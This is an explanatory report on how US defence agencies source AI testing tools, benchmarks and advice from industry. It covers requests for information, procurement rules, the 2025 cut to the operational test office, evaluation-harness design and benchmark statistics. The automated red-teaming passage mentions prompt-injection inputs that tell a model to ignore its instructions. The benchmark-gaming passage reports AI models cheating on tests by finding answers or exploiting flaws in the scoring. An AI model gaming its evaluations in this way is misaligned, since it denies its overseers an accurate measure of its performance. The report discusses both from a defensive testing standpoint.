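# How defence agencies obtain AI testing tools, feedback and evaluation capacity from industry

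## What testing military AI involves and why agencies look outside for it

Defence ministries use test and evaluation (T&E) to measure whether a system works, is safe and suits its mission. Armed forces have long tested rifles, radars and aircraft this way before troops depend on them. Now that they buy artificial intelligence (AI), they have to test that too, and they increasingly turn to private firms for testing software, sets of test questions, people to attack the models, and advice on organising the work. The fullest public record of this comes from the United States, whose Department of Defense (DoD) has also used the name Department of War since 2025.

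### Developmental and operational testing

The US military divides test and evaluation (T&E) into two kinds. Developmental testing is meant to find faults while engineers are still building a system and have time to change its design. In operational testing, military users try the system under realistic conditions to find out whether they can do their job with it. Operational testers judge its effectiveness, suitability (whether troops can use it and keep it running), survivability and, for weapons, lethality.

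To test a program that picks out vehicles in drone video, a developmental tester would run it on thousands of labelled images and count the hits and misses. An operational tester would give it to an analyst on shift, with bad weather, a poor data link and an enemy who hides trucks under netting, and see whether the analyst finds more trucks with the program than without it. A good score on the images does not guarantee a good result on the shift. In a report on testing military AI, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned that technical measures may not track operational performance and urged programme offices to keep revising their metrics with testers and operators (CNAS, 2025).

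AI makes both kinds of test harder, partly because its behaviour varies. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Department of Defense's rulebook for operational testing of AI, tells testers to allow for randomness because the same training data can produce different models on different training runs. Many models also give different answers to the same question, so one successful trial is weak evidence that a system is reliable. A system that fails one time in twenty has about a 60% chance of passing ten trials in a row. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once needs 59 trials of a single task under one set of conditions.

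Behaviour also depends on data. Testers can read the rules that programmers write for ordinary software, but a machine-learning model draws its rules from patterns in its training data, and nobody can be sure how it will behave in field conditions that differ from that data. The manual recommends four separate data sets. Developers train the model on the first and tune it with the second. Developers and testers share the third so that both measure the finished model in the same way. Testers keep the fourth to themselves, which guards against developers tuning the system to the test, deliberately or not. This last set shares no items with the others, mixes familiar conditions with new ones, and should grow over time.

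Models also change quickly, and a new version may fail where the old one succeeded, so old results do not simply carry over. Under the manual, testing should keep pace with model development and continue after fielding, with a monitoring plan that triggers new tests when the design or the environment changes. That is hard to do under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI memorandum of January 2026, which calls for the newest models to be in service within 30 days of their public release. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a US Navy engineering officer, puts the usual wait for an authority to operate (the security approval a system needs before it runs on a government network) at three to six months or longer.

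The manual also has a large gap. It mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. When the DoD issued it in December 2024, it deferred coverage of generative AI, which writes text and code, until test procedures for it matured. The department has since been buying generative AI in quantity.

Finally, testing has to cover the people who use the system. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) asks developmental testers to examine whether users trust a system to the right degree, and to pass the findings to the people who design it and those who plan its use. Users can trust a system too little as well as too much. In an air-combat programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, expert pilots could override the AI flying the aircraft, and often did so too early because its tactics looked strange to them.

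### The agencies and the firms

Six American bodies recur in this field.

- The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) leads the DoD's adoption of data and AI. It also issues guidance on testing AI and coordinates the development of common testing tools.
- The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) brings commercial technology into the armed forces, mostly through fast prototype agreements.
- The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) produces intelligence on foreign militaries, and wants a testing capability for the AI it uses in that work.
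- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the US intelligence agencies, civilian and military.
- The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) heads an independent office in the Pentagon that oversees operational and live-fire testing. The armed services' own test agencies run most of the tests; DOT&E reviews their plans and reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress.
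- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a civilian body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement institute. It evaluates commercial AI models and works with their developers on testing.

A private firm can take several roles in testing military AI. It may develop the model under test. It may build the testing tool, often an evaluation harness, which is software that connects to a model, gives it tasks, records and scores what it does, and reports the result. It may write benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. It may hire out testers, for example for red-teaming, which means attacking or misusing a system under controlled conditions to find its failures. Or it may only advise. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEVV) Capability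 Request for Information* asks companies for advice, including their expertise, lessons learned and recommended strategies, so that the agency can set up its own AI testing.

One firm can hold several of these roles at once. Scale AI, a company known for preparing training data, began work with the DoD in February 2024 on a framework for testing AI models, including benchmarks for defence tasks. It has also been developing AI tools, with Anduril and Microsoft, for the US commands responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo by a fellow on one of its programmes, describes both projects. Scale therefore helps to design the DoD's tests while selling in the market where the DoD will use them. The memo reports no case of Scale grading its own product, and experience of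 building AI systems is useful for testing them. But procurement lawyers call this situation an organisational conflict of interest, because a firm's other business gives it a reason or an advantage that could bias its work for the government.

### Why agencies go outside

Agencies are short of people who can test AI. The trade news site MeriTalk reported a finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, that the DoD shed more than 78,000 civilian employees in 2025. That was about 10% of the total, against a goal of 5% to 8%, and the GAO added that the department had not consistently analysed the effects. The figure covers every civilian occupation, so it measures the shortage of AI testers only indirectly. DIA's request is more direct evidence, since an agency with a settled AI testing operation would have less need to ask companies how to establish one.

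The services also have the specialists they employ repeat each other's work. Courtney pointed out that each service's test authority decides for itself what evidence is sufficient. If the Navy wanted to adapt an Air Force program that predicts engine faults, its testers would not even have to read the Air Force's results, and would start testing from the beginning.

The other common reason is that commercial tools are ahead of the government's. In March 2026 DIU and ODNI asked industry for an evaluation harness under the name MYSTIC DEPOT. DIU gave pace as the reason, saying the government needs testing infrastructure that works by "continuously assessing new models against mission-specific benchmarks as they are released" (Military Times, 2026). The general-purpose benchmarks and frameworks that the Federation's fellow recommended as models for the DoD, such as Stanford University's HELM,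 came from outside the department. In December 2025 GAO found that DoD test policies lagged behind leading practice on basics such as involving testers early and testing in repeated rounds. The DoD accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations in full and five in part.

The claim that industry leads is plausible, especially for generative AI, but it rests more on what the government lacks than on any measurement of what firms sell. None of this evidence compares tools directly, since DIU was describing something it wanted to buy and GAO was judging written policies for weapons of every kind.

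### The 2025 cut to DOT&E

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink, citing an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" slowing the delivery of weapons to troops (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025). He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

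Accounts of the size of the cut differ because they use different baselines. A defence official told DefenseScoop that 94 people worked in the office before the order. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) used GAO's count of authorised civilian posts, which is higher. The number of programmes under the office's oversight comes from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

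| Measure | Before the order | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | 94 (82 civilian, 12 military) | 45 ordered (30 civilian, 15 military) |
| Authorised civilian posts | 126, of which 106 had someone in them | 30 in June 2025; 45 by January 2026 |
| Programmes under oversight | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 |

Hegseth cut the office by about half according to the official's headcount, or by about three quarters if only authorised civilian posts are counted. GAO's own figures are also inconsistent. Its table of posts by unit adds up to 89 for May 2025, not 126, perhaps because it has no rows for two directorates that the reorganisation abolished.

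One of those two handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). DOT&E had also issued the AI testing manual less than six months earlier and had committed to updating it for generative AI. But new cyber and space units recovered staff faster than most of the office.

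Action officers, the DOT&E staff who follow individual programmes, told GAO that they each now had more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. GAO agreed that the cut had reduced the office's capacity. It also found that the changes had streamlined some processes, and that programmes had left the oversight list for several reasons, including cancellation and finished testing. It reported a greater risk of faulty systems reaching troops, but no confirmed case.

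The order still drew strong objections. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called it "reckless and damaging". The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) complained that DOT&E's website showed 94 fewer programmes under oversight, worth at least $74.5 billion, two days after the Pentagon had sent her a list of 251. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, took the cut as a signal for faster AI adoption without the checks in use since the 1980s. She doubted that the commercial models the CDAO had just bought would meet normal defence thresholds.

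In November 2025, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," arguing that late weapons also endanger troops. Former officials who spoke to Air & Space Forces Magazine accepted that a smaller DOT&E could speed up fielding, but they feared the loss of independent oversight.

Congress responded in its defence act for fiscal 2026 by requiring the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its statutory job. In August 2026 Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts, writing that he had still produced no analysis to justify them (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). By then DOT&E had also taken its public annual reports offline. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), a DoD official said this was because adversaries could use AI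 to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports.

There is not yet evidence that the cut drove testing work to industry. Hegseth's order also ended DOT&E's contractor support, so the first effect was less outside help. When DIU asked for a harness, it gave the pace of new models as its reason, not a lack of staff at DOT&E. Critics predicted a slower shift toward outside analysis. A writer for Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign-policy magazine, argued that a smaller office would have to rely on analysis from the armed services and the defence industry, neither of which is neutral about the result.

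### The case for keeping testing in government

That worry about neutrality is central to the opposing view, which holds that government should not hand over testing. Khlaaf argued that independent assessment of a company's claims has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems. The Federation's fellow made the more practical argument that government staff know the mission, the classified threats and the unusual cases that arise in the field, and that outside vendors are unlikely to reproduce all of that knowledge. The fellow wanted the DoD to keep its industry partnerships but take over the lead on benchmarking, and to give red-teaming to a unit inside the CDAO.

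Depending on an outside organisation can also leave an agency without access to its test data. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre, manages the Pentagon's raw test data under contract. When the 2025 order stopped that work, DOT&E's staff lost access to the data for about two months. GAO has since asked Congress to consider whether the DoD needs its own repository.

But DOT&E was never self-sufficient. Before 2025 it relied on the Institute, on MITRE (another non-profit), on the company Applied Research Associates and on Virginia Tech to watch tests, analyse data and help write reports. Few people want to end such support, and in the same 2026 act Congress told the Secretary to pay for some of it. The main disagreement is over which parts of testing the government can safely hand to outsiders. A harness seems the easiest to buy, because government staff can check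 it by running cases whose answers they already know. Held-out test data, the pass mark and the final judgement are much riskier to hand over, since whoever controls them controls the result. Under the DoD's manual, government testers already keep the held-out data.

Keeping those parts in-house still takes people who can write good tests for AI, and they are in short supply. The Federation's fellow proposed doubling a $10 million testing and research budget, partly to recruit them. The fellow also estimated that benchmarking one advanced model can cost millions of dollars. The estimate is shaky because its example was GPT-3, which dates from 2020, but if it is roughly right, the extra money would not cover many such benchmarks.

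## Asking industry what exists: requests for information

An agency with few people who understand AI testing often has to find out what is on sale before it can decide what it needs. In the United States, it can issue a request for information (RFI), a public notice in which it asks firms for ideas and facts without offering a contract. DIA used an RFI to seek advice on AI testing.

### What an RFI commits each side to

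Most US agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). It lets an agency issue an RFI when it wants to know about prices, delivery, the market or what firms can do, but does not currently intend to award a contract. The agency can choose any format. It must state that it does not intend to award a contract on the basis of the RFI or pay for the answers, and that it will treat them as information, not as proposals. Officials must also protect the answers from unauthorised disclosure. The current wording is in section 15.101(c). The law firm Crowell & Moring prints it in full in its *FAR Part 15 Crosswalk*, which compares the old and new regulation.

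An answer to an RFI is not an offer, so the agency cannot accept it to form a contract, and the firm can later charge a different price from the one it mentioned.

The section number is new because the government has been rewriting the FAR since President Trump ordered its simplification in April 2025. The rule on RFIs used to be section 15.201(e), and a standard provision, 52.215-3, contained the warnings about awards and payment. *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 15* (Koses, 2025) explains that the rewrite deletes the provision because section 15.101(c) now covers the same ground. Jeffrey Koses is the senior procurement executive at the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's shared buying. The old provision also required an agency to state the specific purpose of its request, according to SamSearch's *FAR 52.215-3 Request for Information or Solicitation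 for Planning Purposes* (2026), but section 15.101(c) does not.

DoD contracting officers switched to the new text on 16 March 2026, under the Department of War's *Class Deviation* (2026). DIA's request had closed 25 days earlier, so the older rules applied to it. The section numbers may change again, because in June 2026 the government proposed to make the rewrite permanent. PolicyRisk's *Revolutionary Overhaul Part Deux Hits Federal Buying* (2026) describes a plan to move the rules on market research, the wider duty that RFIs help fulfil, from Part 10 to subpart 7.2. The proposals give no date for final rules, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026).

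Unlike a request for information (RFI), a request for proposals (RFP) invites firms to compete for a contract. In a competitive RFP, the agency has to describe its requirement, the expected contract terms, what a proposal must contain, and the factors on which it will judge proposals, with their relative importance. The *Contracting Cone*, a guide from the Defense Acquisition University, states that the agency must then judge proposals by those factors. An agency therefore has to know what it wants before it issues an RFP, and it uses an RFI when it does not know yet. By May 2026, the DoD and ODNI had reached the RFP stage with their evaluation harness and were seeking proposals to test AI against criteria that the government itself would specify (Jamison, 2026, *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*).

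### DIA's request on AI testing

DIA posted its RFI on 12 January 2026 and asked for answers by 6 February. On 4 February it moved the deadline to 19 February, later citing a government shutdown and snow around Washington. The extension gave firms up to 38 days to respond instead of 25, but they learned of it only two days before the original deadline.

The agency wanted common metrics above all. It asked for measures of technical performance that it could standardise and use at scale, and that would also show users, senior leaders and policymakers whether a system is trustworthy and ready for use. It is hard for the same measures to do both. An engineer testing a translation tool might report how often it gets a sentence wrong, but the official who has to approve the tool needs to know whether it gets names, places and dates wrong, which a single average does not show.

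DIA also wanted testing to work at several levels of classification, and named the networks NIPRNET (unclassified), SIPRNET (up to secret) and JWICS (up to top secret). A commercial testing tool that sends every question and answer to its maker's servers over the internet could not run on JWICS, so DIA asked firms to address isolation, data management and security for each network. It was particularly interested in automation that would keep testing a system through development, deployment and daily use.

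Finally, DIA wanted an approach for the whole agency that could still adapt to particular missions. Its listed uses include analysis, collection, operations, targeting and business management. These need different tests, since a mistake in a target list does much more harm than one in a travel budget. The choice also matters outside DIA because the agency has oversight duties across other parts of defence intelligence. DIA said it wanted to build on testing work elsewhere in the DoD and the intelligence agencies without duplicating it, which would help with the problem Courtney described of each service starting again from nothing.

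The notice contains no pass marks, budget, sample task or list of the AI systems that DIA wants to test. It also contains no request for prices, although the FAR allows agencies to use RFIs to collect them for planning. DIA was sensible to leave out pass marks, because it should decide for itself how reliable a targeting aid has to be. Leaving out specific questions and a page limit was less sensible, because one firm could send a product brochure and another an essay on trust, and DIA's staff would have no common basis for comparing them.

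DIA wrote that it wanted the testing capability "to accelerate the adoption and acceptance" of AI. The request came in the same week as a new Pentagon AI strategy and Hegseth's call for an "AI-first" force, according to DefenseScoop's *Defense Intelligence Agency seeks AI validation tools*. Good testing does speed up adoption when the systems work, but it also has to be able to stop a system. DIA's stated aim therefore deserves some caution, because it gives vendors a reason to offer reassurance.

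### The Air Force test centre's request

The Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center (AFOTEC) used an RFI to ask firms whether they would visit and demonstrate AI tools to its test teams, analysts and leaders in sessions of three to four hours. It wanted AI that helps testers do their jobs rather than tools for testing AI. The tools would read requirements documents, suggest what a test should measure, sort files by sensitivity, automate paperwork and search old reports.

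AFOTEC was much more specific than DIA, so firms and staff could both tell what a useful answer would contain. It limited answers to five pages, named five areas and set questions for each, such as how a firm would show that its search tool gives accurate answers with citations. It also openly described its own problems. Staff had no searchable archive, relied on single individuals such as the historian to find things, and had lost data catastrophically. Extracting important information from scanned documents by hand took thousands of hours.

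Demonstrations also have a weakness, because the seller usually picks the examples. A search tool can do very well on twenty clean documents and fail on forty years of bad scans. AFOTEC could guard against this by giving every firm the same set of unclassified AFOTEC files on the day of the demonstration, and asking some questions that the files cannot answer. AFOTEC's notice already lists a "hallucination grader", a check for invented answers, among the features it is seeking. Staff could apply the same check to the demonstration.

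AFOTEC also used its RFI to decide which firms to invite to its event. Its technical evaluators would judge the written answers, and the chosen firms would get hours of conversation with possible future customers. Such meetings are legitimate, but they can give the invited firms useful information. Under section 15.101(d) of the revised FAR, if an agency tells one potential bidder something that bidders need for their proposals, it should make that information public as soon as practicable, to avoid an unfair advantage. AFOTEC had not yet faced this problem when it last updated its notice, because the shutdown had left the event without a date.

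### Asking in public

Outsiders cannot see who answered DIA's or AFOTEC's requests, but public consultations are more open. When agencies sought comments in June 2026 on paperwork requirements under the proposed procurement rules, they warned that they would generally post comments unchanged on regulations.gov, including any confidential business information the sender left in (Federal Register, 2026).

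That consultation was about procurement, not AI, but the same method suits general guidance on AI testing, which is the kind of work CAISI and NIST do. For example, if an agency asks how many times testers should repeat a question to a model and publishes the answers, a university statistician can point out that a vendor's suggested number is too small, and readers can see whether most respondents sell models. With DIA's RFI, nobody outside government can tell how many firms responded or whether any of them also sells the AI that DIA would be testing.

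In public comments, firms are unlikely to reveal details of a product that is still in development, and DIA cannot discuss its classified needs on a public website. But DIA described its wish for common metrics in an unclassified notice, so it could have asked for public comment on that part of the request and taken product details in confidence.

### How the step goes wrong, and what might help

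The most obvious danger is that firms steer the requirement towards what they sell. DIA invited advice as well as facts. A company that sells automated red-teaming will naturally recommend, perhaps sincerely, that DIA measure how many automated attacks a model resists. If DIA then writes that measure into a requirement, the company has an advantage in the competition, and weaknesses that only human attackers find may go unmeasured.

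The revised Part 10, in *FAR Overhaul*, adds to this pressure by requiring agencies to buy commercial products as far as practicable. An agency first looks for a commercial product on an existing government-wide contract. If none fits, it considers whether it could change its requirement so that one does. If that fails, it looks for commercial products elsewhere, and then for products that a firm could modify. This is a reasonable way to buy laptops, and it saves time and money on much software. But when an agency buys a testing tool, the requirement it is most tempted to drop may be the one that matters, such as running on a top-secret network or keeping the test questions from the vendor.

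One remedy is for the agency to write down its needs before it reads any answers. Another is to publish a draft RFP, which the FAR encourages, so that competitors can object to a requirement that only one product meets. Competitors may not object to a requirement that suits all of them but leaves the agency with a weak test, so the agency still needs someone of its own who can spot such a requirement.

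The people with the most useful advice may not answer an RFI, because responses are unpaid. A large contractor has staff whose job is to write them, while a small company may have to take an engineer off a paying project, and an academic with nothing to sell gains little from helping. DIA addressed its invitation to "industry partners", which would not encourage a university laboratory to respond. Because the answers are confidential, no public count shows how badly this skewed the advice DIA received.

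Shorter requests should help. Under Part 10, agencies may ask firms only for the minimum information their market research requires. In Washington Technology's *Rewrite of market research rules aims to give agencies more flexibility* (2025), Koses and Larry Allen, GSA's chief acquisition officer, complain that traditional RFIs produce inconsistent answers that burden the officials who read them. They recommend forms with set questions, and industry days where officials meet many firms at once. GSA also offers to do market research for other agencies and has a tool that shows what the government has paid for similar work. The tool could fill the gap DIA left on prices, but few agencies have probably bought an AI testing system for top-secret networks, so there may be little to compare.

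Officials also need to be willing to talk to firms. The government amended the FAR in 2022 to encourage early contact with industry, as long as no firm gains an unfair advantage. According to the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2022), one respondent to the consultation asked that contracting officers who communicate with firms be protected from bid protests (formal challenges to a purchase). The regulators replied that the rule encourages such contact under certain conditions. Officials who still fear a protest are likely to say little, leaving firms to guess what the agency needs.

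The last problem is that an RFI may not lead to a purchase. There is no public sign so far that DIA bought anything as a result of its RFI. Intelligence Community News, a trade site that follows intelligence contracts, reported the request in January, and its test and evaluation listings in August 2026 showed no DIA award. This is weak evidence, since a trade site could miss a classified contract or an order under an existing contract. DIA may also have used the answers to improve its own methods, which would be a good outcome. In June the Defense Intelligence Agency (2026) issued another RFI for a separate project, an AI system to help it with procurement.

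Firms that hear nothing back have less reason to answer the next request. The FAR's advisory multistep process addresses this. An agency publishes a general description of what it plans to buy and the criteria it will use, and firms send information about themselves. The agency must then tell each firm in writing whether it is likely to be a serious competitor and, if not, the general reason. Firms that get a discouraging reply can still bid. A small testing company would learn early whether a full proposal was worth the expense. The process takes more work than an RFI and only makes sense once an agency has a purchase in mind, which DIA may not have had.

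These remedies are plausible, but there is little evidence for them. GSA's advice comes from experienced officials rather than from a comparison of requests with and without forms. Such a comparison would not be difficult, because agencies already have to document their market research. They could publish the number of answers, the share from small firms and universities, and whether a purchase followed, without revealing what any firm wrote.

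## Specifying the tool: the evaluation harness and benchmarks sought in 2026

DIU and ODNI published their requirements for MYSTIC DEPOT on 11 March 2026 and gave firms until 24 March to respond. They wanted an evaluation harness and a method for building benchmarks around government work, both of which had to be usable on classified material.

According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing*, officials intend to use the harness in several programmes and told firms not to design it around any single one. A shared harness lets an Army office and an intelligence agency compare results, and neither has to buy its own. But a mistake in the scoring software affects every programme at once.

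The officials wanted a harness that works with any vendor's AI, partly because the department expects to change models often. Rand Waldron, a vice president at the cloud company Oracle, said defence officials did not want to commit to one model when they might need another six months later (Defense One, 2026). He also expected different models to suit different work, such as writing code or analysing data. An agency that switches models this often needs to test them all the same way.

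DIU calls notices like this one "areas of interest". In its general guidance, DIU describes them as broader problem statements than a traditional solicitation, which leaves room for solutions its staff did not foresee. That probably explains why the press accounts of MYSTIC DEPOT list many capabilities but no sample task, minimum number of tasks or required scoring accuracy.

### The parts of a harness

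Suppose an intelligence office wants a model to read thirty reports about a foreign port each morning and list the warships that have left, giving the departure time and supporting report for each. The office knows the right answers for 400 past mornings.

The model interface connects the harness to the system under test. Developers use different formats for requests and replies, so each model needs a small adapter that translates between its format and a common one. DIU wanted a standard, "pluggable" design of this kind, according to Peck, a Defense News correspondent. When a new model comes out, an engineer can add it by writing one adapter, without changing the 400 port tasks. The interface should also record the model's exact version, its settings and the instructions it received, because nobody can repeat a result without them.

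DIU asked for a harness that can assess any AI system, which is hard to do with one interface because systems return different kinds of output. A chatbot returns text, while an image detector returns boxes around objects. An agent, a model that carries out a series of actions such as searching files or running programs, returns a record of what it did. Adapters allow one harness to run all of these, but they do not make the scores comparable. An office choosing between a chatbot and an agent for the port job would have to give both the same thirty reports and judge the final list each one produces.

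The execution engine sends out each task, enforces time limits, and clears anything left over from the previous task so that one answer cannot influence the next. For an agent, it must also provide a sealed test environment, since an agent that can delete files should not do so on a real system.

How the engine handles failures can change the result. Suppose model A times out on 3% of the port tasks and gets 88% of the rest right. If the engine drops the timeouts, A scores 88%. If it counts them as failures, A scores a little over 85%. An analyst who never received the list would count a timeout as a failure, but an engineer might fairly blame a faulty test server. Officials should settle the rule before they see any scores.

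The measurement and scoring system marks the answers. For ship names and sailing times, a program can compare the model's list with the correct one. Longer answers need judgement, but expert graders are slow and expensive, so many testers use another AI model as the grader, and that model makes mistakes too. If the grader marks 5% of right answers wrong and 5% of wrong answers right, a model that deserves 88% would score about 84%, and one that deserves 84% would score about 81%, which narrows the gap between them slightly. A grader that errs more often against one model than another is worse, because it can reverse their ranking. Testers can catch this by having experts mark a sample of each model's answers without knowing which model wrote them.

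The output and reporting layer presents scores in a form officials can use. DIU wanted results that decision makers could easily understand and act on, including a statement of what counts as a good score. For the port task, a useful report would show how often the model missed a ship, how often it reported one that wasn't there, and how sure the testers are of both figures. The harness should also keep the result of each task, because some of the most useful comparisons between models depend on them.

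Finally, DIU wanted continuous monitoring that would automatically bring in new models and evaluate them. A vendor may update a model without changing its name, so the harness has to rerun a fixed set of tasks and look for a drop in performance. If staff run this check daily with a threshold that an unchanged model trips 5% of the time, they will get about 18 false alarms a year. Requiring two alarms in a row would cut that to about one, but staff would notice a real drop a day later.

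Much of this already exists in software that anyone can download. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, mentions OpenAI Evals, a framework for more open-ended tests. CSIS found that such efforts still centre on commercial work such as coding and summarising. An agency could probably adapt a framework like this for the interface, engine and basic scoring. It would be harder to find one that also runs on classified networks, imitates a failing data link and supports trials with human users, so an agency would mostly be paying a vendor for those features.

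### Closed networks, bad connections and attacks

DIU wanted to deploy the harness on air-gapped networks, which are isolated from outside networks. The harness, the model under test, the tasks and any grader model must therefore all be inside the network. Staff bring in updates by hand after a security check, so the harness on a top-secret network may lag behind the unclassified copy.

Test results do not transfer easily between networks either. A vendor may offer an older or differently configured version of its model on the classified network, so a score from the public version is weak evidence of how that one performs. The simplest check is to run the same unclassified tasks on both networks, which doesn't require moving any secret material. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, staff know that the model or the harness is not the same on both.

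Troops also use software where communications are poor, which the military calls denied, degraded, intermittent or limited (DDIL) conditions. DIU asked for a harness that can reproduce these conditions in a controlled way. A simulator can do this by limiting bandwidth, adding delay and dropping some of the data. DaScient's *Evaluation Framework*, a vendor's documentation for a different DIU solicitation, describes preset network profiles like these. The vendor also tests whether the software "remain[s] useful when connectivity is degraded or absent".

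For the port task, a tester might cut the connection after the model has read twenty of the thirty reports. A good product would save its work and warn the analyst that ten reports are missing, rather than present the partial list as complete. For a fair comparison of two products, the simulator has to cut the connection at the same point in the task for both.

This test measures the whole product more than the model. A small model that runs on a laptop will keep working if the connection is lost, while a much better one in a distant data centre will stop answering. An office with reliable communications might prefer the better model, so it should compare the scores with and without the simulated fault rather than average them. A simulator cannot reproduce the surprises of a real exercise, so operational testers would still have to try the product in the field.

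The harness would also support automated red-teaming. This generally means sending the model a library of hostile inputs and recording which ones succeed. Some inputs tell the model to ignore its instructions, and others hide misleading text in a document it has to read, such as one of the thirty port reports. Staff can run the same library against every new version to see whether an update has reopened an old weakness. But a model that resists every attack in the library may still be vulnerable to others, so people need to keep looking for untried attacks to add.

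### Turning a mission into a benchmark

The harness is of little use without good tasks, and few public ones exist for military work. By CSIS's count, studies of benchmarks for language models rose from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, but only about 2% concerned defence. Most of the defence studies dealt with text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity. The count came from a simple search of a public preprint site, so it missed anything classified. CSIS also has a stake in the finding, because it used the article to launch its own benchmarking project. But the Federation of American Scientists memo also concluded that the DoD lacked standard, enforceable safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended uses.

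DIU asked vendors for a methodology as well as benchmarks, and the news site ExecutiveGov reported that they also had to supply training materials. This is one of the best features of the request, because a firm can teach government staff how to write tasks and leave the sensitive ones to them, so it never needs to see the questions that decide which model passes.

The work starts with eliciting requirements, which means finding out from the people who do the job what the AI has to get right. Port analysts, for example, will readily describe an ordinary morning but may forget the one two years ago when a ship left under another ship's name. An interviewer who asks only about typical work will produce a benchmark of easy cases, so it helps to ask about past mistakes too.

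Staff then split the mission into measurable tasks. The port job might become four: find every ship the reports mention, notice when two names refer to the same ship, choose between conflicting sailing times, and recognise when the reports do not give an answer. Splitting the job this way shows where a model fails, but it can also make a weak model look strong. A model that gets each of five steps right 95% of the time, independently of the others, gets the whole job right only 77% of the time. A benchmark therefore needs some tasks that cover the whole job.

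CSIS raised a deeper objection to this step. Commercial testers can put a price on a solved software problem, but not on a commander's decision, which has to balance risk, time, law and changing intelligence. CSIS suggested testing these systems as the military would test junior staff officers, by how well they interpret a commander's intent and cope with ambiguity. This describes well what some uses require, but such tests are difficult to mark because two experienced officers can disagree about whether a plan is sound. Benchmarks for planning tools might have to measure narrower things, such as whether the plan ignored a legal limit or relied on a bridge that no longer exists, and leave the overall judgement to people.

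The inputs need as much care as the questions. Real port reports contain spelling mistakes, repeated paragraphs and contradictions. If a contractor tidies them up, the model will score higher, but the contractor will learn less about how it would work in the office.

Scoring rules should reflect how serious each kind of mistake is. For the port job, missing a departed warship may be much worse than wrongly listing one that is still in harbour, because an analyst can check the ships on the list but will not look for one that was left off. The office could report the two kinds of error separately or give a missed ship more weight. The weights reflect a judgement about the mission, so the office should choose them before it knows which model they would help.

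DIU also wanted baselines, scores to compare other scores with, from open models, which an agency can download and run on its own machines. Nobody can change a downloaded copy remotely, so the same copy can serve as a reference for years, and it can run on any network. If it scores 80% on the port tasks and an expensive new product scores 82%, the office has reason to ask whether the product is worth its price. Open models improve quickly, though, so a baseline from an old one will make every new product look better than it should. The office needs to add newer open models now and then while keeping the old copy for continuity.

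Validation checks whether the benchmark measures what its writers intended. ExecutiveGov listed three properties that vendors had to ensure. A benchmark is valid if high scores go with good work, which testers could check by seeing whether the office's best analysts outscore its trainees. It is reliable if repeating it gives nearly the same result, which they can test by running one model several times and by having two experts mark the same answers. It should also distinguish levels of performance. If a weak open model and a strong one both score 97%, the tasks are too easy to help anyone choose between them.

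Resistance to gaming matters because firms want high scores and some models find shortcuts on their own. In work published by NIST, CAISI staff found models cheating on coding and cybersecurity tests. They distinguished between models that obtain information revealing the answer and models that exploit flaws in the scoring. A harness can reduce both risks by cutting off internet access when the task does not need it and keeping the scoring software out of the model's reach. Evaluators should also read the record of any surprising success. For the port tasks, they could change ship names and dates between versions so that a model that had memorised an old answer would get it wrong.

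Benchmarks become outdated as ships change, analysts take on new duties, and models improve until most of them pass. If staff keep some old tasks in each new edition, they can compare scores on those to tell whether a lower overall score means a worse model or a harder test. Upkeep also takes expert time. If a cleared specialist needs four hours to write and check one port task, 400 tasks take 1,600 hours and 1,600 tasks take 6,400 hours, or more than three years of one person's work.

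### How many tasks it takes to rank two models

Whether 400 tasks are enough depends on how close the models are in accuracy. Suppose the office tests two models on 400 port tasks each. Model A gets 352 right (88%) and model B gets 336 (84%). A looks better, but some of the difference may be luck, since a different set of 400 tasks would have produced slightly different scores.

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a measurement. For two separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the gap is √(0.88 × 0.12/400 + 0.84 × 0.16/400), or about 2.4 percentage points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of ±4.8 points, so the 95% interval for the true gap runs from about -0.8 to +8.8 points. Because this interval includes zero, the test result is not enough to rank the two models.

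The table shows the effect of using fewer or more tasks. The last column gives the chance that the test would detect a true four-point advantage for A, meaning that the whole interval would lie above zero.

| Tasks per model | 95% interval for the gap, in points | Chance of detecting a true 4-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | -9.6 to +17.6 | 8% |
| 400 | -0.8 to +8.8 | 37% |
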